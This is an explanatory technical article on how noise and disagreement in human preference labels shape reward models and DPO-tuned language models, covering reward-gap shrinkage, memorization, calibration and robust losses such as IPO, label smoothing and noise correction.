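# Does noise and disagreement among labelers turn into hedging or randomness in trained models?

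## What noise, disagreement, hedging and randomness mean here

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using people's choices between pairs of replies. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, and preference tuning makes it more likely to give the replies that people like better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learning from unreliable feedback, lists GPT-6, Claude 5 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers rely on it.

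Labelers get tired and misread things, and they also differ in taste. A model trained on their labels might become vague or unpredictable on the questions that split them, depending on what each step of training does with the labels. To tell whether it does, we need to distinguish noise, disagreement, hedging and randomness, which people often confuse in ordinary speech.

### From a comparison to a tuned model

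A labeler reads a prompt and two replies to it, usually written by language models, and says which reply is better, often on a graded scale. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale used for the early Claude models that forces the labeler to favor one reply. In some datasets, a language model does the labeling; GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference. The result is a preference label, one recorded choice between two replies to the same prompt.

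Some datasets combine several labelers' opinions into one label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five labels per pair, averaged the three that agreed most, and rounded the result. Pairs that rounded to zero, the closest to a tie, stayed in the public release, but the team excluded them when training reward models.

As a running example, suppose 100 labelers compare the same two replies, A and B, and 80 prefer A. Before tuning, the model was equally likely to produce either. Real pairs seldom get more than a handful of labels, but using 100 keeps the arithmetic simple.

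In RLHF the next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a predicted 50% for A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to minimize a pairwise loss, usually the logistic one:

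loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one, and it rises steadily as the rejected reply moves further ahead. In the running example, the 80 labels for A raise the gap between A's score and B's, and the 20 for B lower it. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.65 at a gap of 3. It is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the predicted share for A is exactly 80%. These numbers are the same whether the 20 labels for B were mistakes or sincere preferences.

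Then comes the tuning itself. The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over replies. It writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers. Without a brake the policy can drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore penalize departures from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference tuning:

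maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a small β permits large departures. The objective rewards a high score and penalizes divergence, but it has no term that rewards the policy for choosing A as often as the labelers did.

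Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give the standard form, in which π is the probability that the policy assigns to a reply and π_ref the probability under the reference model:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log σ(m)

This is the same logistic loss with the margin m in place of the reward gap. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is zero for every pair and the implied prediction is 50%. Training on each label then raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Cho and colleagues point out that a backwards label directly pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

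Both routes can produce a more or less decisive model. Decisiveness is how strongly a reward model or policy favors one reply over another. In a reward model, it is the gap between the replies' scores, and in a policy, it is how unequal their probabilities are.

### Two reasons for a vote against the majority

Label noise consists of recorded choices that differ from what the labeler would choose on careful reflection. *CleanRM*, by Pan and colleagues, gives a clear example in which a user wants to reschedule something to 10 AM. One reply gets the time right and the other changes it to 2 PM. A labeler who marks the 2 PM reply as better has made a mistake and would correct it on a second look. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a label is recorded the wrong way round.

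Disagreement means that different labelers sincerely prefer different replies. In a second pair from the same paper, one reply offers concrete help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. A labeler who picks reassurance hasn't made a mistake and might well pick it again if asked another day.

Pan and colleagues nevertheless count both as noise. They assume that every item has one true preference. In the second pair they suppose it is the practical reply, so they treat a vote for comfort as a corrupted observation of that preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common abstraction in RLHF as a stable target preference with labelers' differences as noise around it. This convention makes proofs possible, but it also treats the minority as mistaken by definition.

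A single record typically holds the prompt, the two replies and the choice, so a vote for B looks the same whether the labeler preferred B or preferred A and made a mistake. Collecting more labels from more people helps less than one might expect, because different combinations of error and disagreement can produce the same split. The 80–20 split could occur if everyone prefers A and the flip rate is 20%, if 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B and nobody errs, or if 90% prefer A, 10% prefer B and the flip rate is 12.5% (90 × 0.875 + 10 × 0.125 = 80). Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so their method needs a small set of labels already known to be clean.

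Asking the same person twice is more informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people like chatbots to use personal information, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% where they had said "slightly". If each person had a fixed preference and erred independently on both days, 68% consistency would imply an error rate of 20% per answer, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That error rate would be enough to produce the 80–20 split among people who all agree. The estimate is rough because the sample is tiny and a repeat verdict of "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

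Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested self-consistency differently, by comparing labelers' direct choices with their ratings. They gave each of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, to two of 33 graduate students, who could answer A, B or neither. The two students matched 59% of the time. The same students also rated every reply separately from 1 to 5, and the preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, hardly more often than the two students matched each other. Some of this inconsistency must come from the change of task, and Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that ratings and direct choices measure somewhat different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had already reported that ratings and rankings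 can yield contradictory preferences for 60% of feedback data.

The phrase "on careful reflection" assumes that reflection would reveal a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often would not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever seems salient. Repeating a question exposes some of these answers, but it doesn't reveal that labelers interpret the question differently. A labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass every retest, while answering a different question from a colleague who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The unstable answers also don't simply cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators in experiments on two datasets, the majority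 verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Occasionally, a record contains enough extra information to reveal an annotation error by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, treats a pair as an error if the chosen reply has a lower quality grade than the rejected one. This check misses errors that are consistent with the grades.

### How noisy the public datasets are

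Published estimates of label noise range from about 1% to nearly 50%, largely because the methods count different things. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the widest spread in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags entries whose label conflicts with a classifier's prediction, on five datasets.

| Dataset | Who labeled | Entries | Share flagged |
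|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The flags come from a classifier, and the figures involve no human relabeling. If 47.8% were the actual flip rate, the SHP labels would be barely better than coin tosses. The analysis also uses labels on single replies, whereas HH-RLHF records comparisons. The HH-RLHF training set has about 160,000 comparisons and the analysis has 321,600 entries, so each comparison was apparently split into two replies, one marked good and one bad. A reply can be poor and still win its comparison, so a classifier that evaluates it alone may flag a sound choice. The 39% therefore probably overstates the share of mistaken comparisons.

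Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, used 13 data-cleaning methods to identify suspect labels, then compared models trained on the cleaned data with models trained on all of it. For the two methods that let them vary the amount removed, they put the best proportion at 20% to 30%, in line with an earlier estimate of the noise in HH-RLHF. In their results, however, the best proportion ranges from 10% to 40% depending on the dataset and the measure. They also acknowledge that preference data has no ground truth, so they cannot count how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

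Much of what cleaning tools flag as noise is something other than flipped labels. Yeh and Li compared removing suspect labels with flipping them, which would repair the data if the labels were merely backwards. Removal worked better in most cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where they identified suspects by a majority vote of six reward models, the tuned model's average score from an independent reward model was 8.48 after removal, 6.32 with no cleaning and 3.18 after flipping. They also read 50 of the suspect entries in another dataset, HelpSteer2, and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions. A re-annotation study, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), lists human mistakes as one of six sources of unreliability, alongside subjective prompts and differing criteria.

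Agreement between labelers gives another kind of estimate, but it depends heavily on which data the curators have already removed. A common measure is weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev obtained 0.43 on all their pairs and 0.72 after dropping the 13% with the widest disagreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but only after removing outlying labels and the pairs that still showed large disagreement. They dropped those pairs because the task was overly subjective or because labelers had missed something important, and they did not separate the two cases. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects that discarding all disagreement as error loses real differences in values, but grants that distinguishing those differences from error remains a practical challenge.

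Nobody, then, has a trustworthy flip rate for these datasets. A 20% minority is nonetheless quite ordinary, whatever lies behind it.

### What a model could do with a split vote

Let A be the practical reply from the earlier pair and B the consoling one. A tuned model could always give A. It could give A 80% of the time and B the other 20%. It could always give a third reply, C, which sets out the practical steps, offers sympathy and leaves the user to decide which matters more. Or it could report that most people prefer the practical approach.

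Only the 80–20 mixture is randomness, because the model can reply differently each time it gets the same prompt. Each reply is still as direct as one from a model that always gives A, so a user who asks only once can't tell that the replies vary.

Only C is hedging, which here means wording that expresses doubt, presents several views or avoids committing to one. A model can hedge consistently, giving C to everyone who asks. The report on majority opinion commits, without expressing doubt, to a claim about people that a survey could check, so it isn't hedging, though it may look similar.

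The 100 labels compare only A with B. No labeler judged C, so a policy will move toward C only if training happens to favor it anyway. A split between labelers over two plain answers therefore does not in itself train a model to combine them.

### Measuring variety and confidence

Output entropy measures how varied a policy's replies to one prompt are. If the policy gives reply i with probability p_i, the entropy in bits is

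H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The reference model, with A and B equally likely, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 80–20 mixture has 0.72 bits. A policy that always gives A has zero entropy, and so does one that always gives the hedged answer, C. A fall in entropy is therefore evidence against randomness but not against hedging. Real models can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the measured entropy also depends on whether the researcher counts words, whole replies or distinct meanings.

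Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be explicit, as when a model writes that it is 90% sure, or implicit in the probability it assigns to an answer. A well-calibrated model gets nine in ten answers right when its confidence is 90%. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those differences, weighted by group size.

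Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), a difference of 15 points. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%), a difference of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points, which doesn't show that the model was overconfident in the larger group and underconfident in the smaller. A low ECE also doesn't require high accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

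Calibration in this sense is measured against the truth. A model can be calibrated without matching the spread of opinion among labelers, and vice versa. Suppose labelers split 80–20 between two candidate answers on each of 100 factual questions, and the majority is right on only 50 of them. A model that always puts 80% on the majority answer matches the labelers perfectly, but its ECE is 30 points. A model that always puts 99% on the correct answer is almost perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't match the labelers' split on any question. A model can do both only where the share of labelers who chose an answer equals the chance that the answer is right.

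There may be no correct choice between the practical and the consoling reply, in which case a model could only match the spread of opinion. Even then, the votes may not reflect that spread accurately. A model that copied the labelers' preferences faithfully would give B a fifth of the weight if the 20 votes for B were sincere, but none if they were mistakes by people who all prefer A.

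## How label noise changes the reward gaps a model learns

The pairwise loss treats mistaken labels the same as correct ones, so every flipped label pushes the reward gap the wrong way. The effect depends on how many labels cover the same kind of comparison and how long training continues.

### With unlimited labels, noise shrinks the gap

Suppose 80–20 is the split that labelers would produce on careful reflection. Let p be the share who prefer A, here 0.8, and let ε be the flip rate. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

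q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The first form adds the unflipped votes for A to the flipped votes for B. The second shows more plainly that flips multiply the distance between A's share and one half by 1 − 2ε. If 30% of labels flip, the factor is 0.4, and a true split of 80–20 is recorded as 62–38.

The average logistic loss at a reward gap g is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

and its slope is σ(g) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) = q, at a gap of ln(q / (1 − q)). Flipping 30% of the labels reduces the gap for the 80–20 pair from 1.39 to 0.49. The DPO margin m shrinks in the same way.

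The table gives the gap with the lowest average loss for four kinds of pair.

| Flip rate | 60–40 pair | 80–20 pair | 99–1 pair | Unanimous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | no limit |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has a higher reward than B in every column where the flip rate is below one half. Above one half, most labels are wrong, so B has the higher reward.

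The last column shows the largest gap possible with label noise. Even if every labeler prefers A, a 10% flip rate produces a 90–10 split in the recorded labels, so no gap can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. At a 20% flip rate, the limit falls to 1.39, the same gap as when labelers split 80–20 and make no errors.

Label noise shrinks the reward gaps for strong preferences the most. At a 30% flip rate, the 60–40 pair keeps about 40% of its original gap, and the 99–1 pair keeps only 18%. The pairs stay in the same order, but a near-unanimous preference no longer stands out much from a solid majority.

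A reward model gives each reply a single score, which is used in every comparison involving that reply. Suppose A beats B 80–20 and B beats a third reply, D, 80–20. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gaps add up, so A's score is 2.77 above D's. At a 30% flip rate, the recorded shares imply gaps of 0.49 between A and B, 0.49 between B and D, and 0.74 between A and D. No three scores can produce all of these gaps, because the first two add up to 0.98. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit has gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.82, which keeps the ranking correct but no longer matches the recorded shares.

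All of this assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but people probably make more mistakes when two replies are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychology to simulate such a labeler, who is more likely to choose the better reply when the true gap is larger. If the probability of choosing the better reply is σ(true gap / ω), the loss is lowest when the learned gap equals the true gap divided by ω. With ω = 2, a gap of 1.39 becomes 0.69 and a gap of 4.60 becomes 2.30. The learned gap has no upper limit under this kind of noise, and no value of ω reverses the order of the replies.

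### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran the most direct test in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of human comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website. They swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a growing share of the pairs, then trained reward models on the resulting data, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

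As the share of flipped labels rose, the probability a reward model assigned to the better reply moved toward 0.5. This happened for every dataset and model size, though to different extents. Some datasets produced more confident reward models than others when the original labels were used, but this difference disappeared when many labels were flipped.

Confidence fell fastest in models trained on HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena data. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was already noisier. That could explain its faster drop, because added flips compound with existing errors. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to 40% (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). At that rate, a pair that labelers split 80–20 would keep only about a sixth of its reward gap.

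Label noise reduced accuracy much less than confidence. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better reply higher by any margin, so shrinking the gaps does not by itself lower accuracy. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which is generous to their weakest results. The reward model built on Llama2-7B kept only 84.9% of its best accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. Random guessing gets half the pairs right, so if a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave 55%, only five points above chance.

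They also found that noise improved calibration. Reward models built on Llama2-7B-chat were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

The derivation above does not predict this improvement for a model that starts out well calibrated. Such a model would predict 80% on an 80–20 pair, and flipping 30% of its training labels would lower the prediction to 62%, leaving it underconfident by 18 points. The improvement therefore suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and that shrinkage happened to offset some of that overconfidence. Lower calibration error at high noise is also not a sign that the reward model has learned more, since Shen and colleagues note that a constant prediction of 50% would have zero calibration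 error in their setup.

### When the ranking survives

Real training uses a finite number of labels, so flips can outnumber correct labels in some part of the data by chance. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a bound on how often this leads a model to rank a new pair wrongly. They consider both kinds of noise described above, flips with a constant probability ε and choices that become more random as the true gap narrows. Their results cover DPO and related losses that train the policy without a separate reward model.

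The proof requires simplifying assumptions about the data. A language model represents each prompt internally as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Im and Li assume that these points form two clusters on the surface of a sphere. The right reply is one token (a word or piece of a word) for prompts in one cluster and a different token for prompts in the other. They describe the geometry by the angle between the clusters' centers and a concentration γ, which is larger when the clusters are tighter. They also assume that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

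If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is at most

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant, provided that the flip rate stays below

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) )

N is the number of training examples. The bound on errors doesn't contain ε, so noise below the threshold doesn't weaken it. The threshold approaches one half as N grows, which matches the result for unlimited labels.

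A lemma in the proof gives explicit constants for a condition of the same form. With γ = 2, the condition holds for flip rates up to about 1% with 200 examples, 31% with 2,000 and 43% with 20,000. With looser clusters (γ = 1), the limit for 2,000 examples is only 22%. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may tolerate higher flip rates.

The ranking becomes fragile when the clusters are loose or close together, when there are few examples, or when the flip rate is near one half. Im and Li show that the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 6 times as much data as with clean labels at a 30% flip rate, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. At exactly 50%, the expected error is one half regardless of the amount of data.

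They tested these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements expressing particular traits. They chose these datasets because the labels are cleaner than HH-RLHF's. The model's representations of the two kinds of example were 18.3 units apart for one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades, but only 5.1 apart for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. As more labels were flipped, accuracy on the well-separated trait stayed high for longer, while accuracy on the other began to fall almost linearly at a lower flip rate.

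The separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the harder trait, it was 3.3 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. The smaller model was the least robust to flipped labels, and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. So how much noise is tolerable in a dataset can depend on which model is trained on it.

The persona tasks are much simpler than ordinary preference data, where replies run to hundreds of words and the better one may differ from the worse in many ways. The theorem also concerns only which reply scores higher and does not limit how wide the gap becomes if training continues past the early phase.

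### One label per pair

The shrinkage derivation assumed that the loss averages many labels for the same two replies. Most datasets have only one label per pair, or an aggregate that training treats as a single label. With a single label in favor of A, q is 1 and the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it a little. The loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and lower still at 10.

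*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection with the same 80% preference as the running example. A few labels can easily all favor A by chance. With three labels, the probability is 0.8³, or 51%. A single label is always unanimous, and it favors the wrong reply one time in five. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy for those rewards then gives the losing reply zero probability, however strong the penalty for departing from the reference model.

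Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, under two assumptions, DPO makes the reward gap between chosen and rejected replies grow without limit for every β. The assumptions are that no reply appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each reply's probability independently. A larger β only slows the growth. They argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, because real datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

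This proof doesn't account for similarity between prompts, which lets labels on some pairs offset noisy labels on others. Suppose there are 100 prompts from people in distress, each with a practical reply, a consoling reply and one label. Labelers favor the practical reply 80–20 on every prompt, and the data happen to contain 80 labels for practical replies and 20 for consoling ones. A model that treats the prompts as alike learns a gap of 1.39 for all of them, just as it would from 100 labels on one pair. A model that can tell the prompts apart can instead learn a gap of 5 in favor of whichever reply the labeler chose for each prompt.

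The second model's average loss on the training data is 0.007, far below the first model's 0.50. On fresh labels for the same prompts, its loss is 1.61, while the first model's is still 0.50. The second model has memorized the 20 minority labels, and on those prompts it ranks the consoling reply first with 99% confidence. If those labels were mistakes, the noise has made the model confident in the wrong ranking.

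Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF has some protection from infinite reward gaps. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, which limits how closely it can fit the data and keeps its scores finite. DPO loses this protection because it removes the reward model. Fisch and colleagues agree, and propose training the policy to match the finite gaps of an explicit reward model. Their method did better than DPO when the training labels were biased for or against longer summaries. That test covers systematic error, which doesn't average out as random flips do.

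### A loss with a finite target

The alternative proposed by Azar and colleagues is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In terms of the DPO margin m, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

loss = (m − ½)²

Under IPO, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of ½ and rises on either side. When there are two replies, the reference model gives them equal probability, and labelers unanimously prefer A, DPO moves all the probability to A whatever the value of β. Under IPO, A's probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore works again, though the policy can still be very lopsided when β is small.

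When labelers split, each label for A pulls the margin m toward +½ and each label for B pulls it toward −½. The average loss is lowest at m = q − ½, which equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The clean 80–20 split gives a margin of 0.30, and a 30% flip rate reduces it to 0.12. Random flips therefore shrink every IPO margin by the same factor, whereas in the logistic case they shrink the margins of strong preferences more.

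Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on a tiny problem with three possible replies and one label for each pair, in which one reply beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. They did not test language models, and they left tests on human preference data to future work.

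Under IPO, a model that memorizes a flipped label still ranks the pair wrongly, but with a margin of ½ instead of one that keeps growing. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which exaggerates slight preferences and mutes strong ones. Other losses build in an assumed flip rate instead.

### Why ten points of noise can cost thirty points of win rate

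Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, report much greater sensitivity to noise than Shen and colleagues did. They used DPO to tune T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. They used a larger reward model, trained on the original human labels, as the ground truth. For each prompt, they sampled eight replies from the starting model, grouped them into four pairs, and labeled the pairs with the reward model, adding noise at rates from 5% to 50%.

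The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the tuned model's reply scored higher than the starting model's. Below a 30% noise rate, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the tuned model still won more than half the time.

Part of the conflict with Shen and colleagues disappears when results are compared at the same noise rates, because the steep losses start at about the rate where they stop calling accuracy robust. Im and Li's scaling suggests why the decline should steepen, since the data needed to recover the ranking quadruples between flip rates of 40% and 45%. A dataset that is ample at 20% noise can therefore be far too small at 45%.

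Accuracy changes only when a reward gap changes sign, but a win rate depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A policy identical to the starting model would win against it about half the time. Smaller gaps leave the policy closer to the starting model, so they can lower the win rate even if every pair is in the right order.

Shrinkage can't fully explain the effects of label noise. With completely random labels, it would leave the policy where it started, at a win rate of about 50%. Gao and colleagues found that the win rate fell below 50%, meaning that training had made the replies worse. This suggests that the model fit chance patterns in a finite set of labels, as Azar and colleagues would expect. A stronger penalty for departing from the reference model generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, a common way to prevent memorization by randomly disabling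 parts of the network during training, hurt considerably.

Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise: random flips, flips that are more likely when the replies are close in quality, and errors from an imperfect reward model. At the same overall rate, all three did about the same harm. Removing low-confidence pairs helped against the second and third types, sometimes even when this discarded more than half the data, because those errors were concentrated among close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. The filter used the same large reward model that defined the correct labels, so it had better information than a developer would have.

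### Training length and data size

Whether a model averages over flipped labels or memorizes them depends partly on when training stops. In DPO, each label's effect on the reward gap is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m is the gap in the label's favor and is positive if the model already agrees with the label. At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so all labels have equal weight. If 30% of the labels on similar pairs are flipped, 70 labels push the gap in the right direction for every 30 that push it in the wrong one, so it initially grows in the right direction at 40% of the speed it would with clean labels.

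Later in training, each flipped label pushes harder than each correct one. Once the model favors the right reply by a margin of 3, a correct label pushes with a force of 0.05 and a flipped one with 0.95. If the model can't distinguish the flipped pairs, their wrong pushes hold the shared margin down, causing shrinkage. If it can, it can satisfy each label separately, and most of the remaining pressure comes from the flipped ones. Long training and a flexible model therefore favor memorization. Im and Li restrict their theorem to the early phase, which they consider closer to practice because developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. Azar and colleagues analyze the end point of training.

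Shen and colleagues measured predictions on test pairs, so their evidence for shrinkage doesn't rule out memorization of the training pairs. A reward model could predict a large gap in favor of the wrong reply on a flipped training pair and still predict a small gap on a new pair. In RLHF the predictions on new pairs matter more, because the reward model scores new replies from the policy. DPO instead trains the policy directly on the flipped pairs. None of these experiments tracked the gaps on flipped pairs during training, so it remains unclear how long a large language model can train before it starts to memorize them.

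More data helps the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, provided that the new labels are for similar comparisons. Shen and colleagues found that some models needed only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of the accuracy they reached with the whole dataset. The whole dataset was therefore four to ten times as large as those models needed, a range that includes the sixfold increase Im and Li's scaling implies for a 30% flip rate. The match may be a coincidence, since HH-RLHF was also the dataset on which Llama2-7B lost the most accuracy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a reward model needs a substantial amount of high-quality data to overcome incorrect labels.

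*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested a larger dataset, with 300,000 labels drawn once from a Bradley–Terry model and then held fixed. About a third of the labels (33.6%) differed from their noiseless counterparts. The scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more samples. Extra passes over the same labels don't average it out, because each pass repeats the same errors.

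## What the noise rate assumed by the training loss does

The plain logistic loss treats every label as correct. Since some labels are wrong, developers can build an assumed flip rate into the loss. Two common ways to do this are label smoothing, which makes the trained model less decisive than the plain loss would, and noise correction, which makes it more decisive.

### Smoothing and correction

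Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a softer one. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, a label for A counts as nine-tenths of a vote for A and one-tenth of a vote for B. Eric Mitchell applied this idea to DPO in a 2023 note, under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give its loss, in which m is the margin in favor of the chosen reply and a is the assumed flip rate:

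smoothed loss = −(1 − a) log σ(m) − a log σ(−m)

The same formula works for a reward model if m stands for the reward gap. In the running example, with a = 10%, the loss pulls the prediction for A toward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The learned gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of 1.39 with the plain loss. Smoothing at 10% has the same effect on the gap as flipping another 10% of the labels.

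Noise correction starts from the idea that flips have already blurred the recorded split, and it tries to undo the blur. Chowdhury and colleagues call their version robust DPO:

corrected loss = [−(1 − a) log σ(m) + a log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2a)

The second term now has the opposite sign. Averaged over the 100 labels, the weight on A is (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.875, and the weight on B is 0.125. The learned gap is ln(0.875/0.125), or 1.95. If 10% of the labelers' choices were flipped and the recorded split was 80–20, the split they intended must have been 87.5–12.5.

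| Loss, with an assumed flip rate of 10% | Target for A | Gap with 80–20 labels | Gap with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 1.39 | no limit |
| Smoothed | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| Corrected | 0.875 | 1.95 | no limit |

If the assumed noise rate is right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the plain loss on clean labels. In the numerator, the term for the correct reply has weight 1 − a when the label is correct (probability 1 − a) and −a when it is flipped (probability a). Its average weight is therefore (1 − a)² − a² = 1 − 2a, which the denominator cancels, and the terms for the wrong reply average to zero.

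The two methods move the gap in opposite directions, although both assume that labels are flipped at random. Under that assumption, a record favors A with probability (1 − a)σ(m) + aσ(−m), where m is A's lead over B, and the exact loss for a label in A's favor is minus the logarithm of this sum. With 80–20 labels, minimizing the exact loss also gives a gap of 1.95, which is larger than the plain loss's 1.39. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact one, because it averages two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of an average. Minimizing that bound gives a gap of 1.05, which is smaller than the plain loss's. Smoothing is therefore a poor way to recover labelers' true preferences. The better case for it comes from pairs with a single label.

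### One label per pair

Under the plain loss, each label pushes the gap in its own favor with a force of 1 − σ(m). Smoothing subtracts a from that force. At a = 10%, the force reaches zero when σ(m) is 0.9, so the gap stops growing at ln 9, or 2.20. A wider gap would shrink back to that value. Like IPO's squared loss, smoothing therefore sets a finite target for the gap even when the labels for a pair are unanimous.

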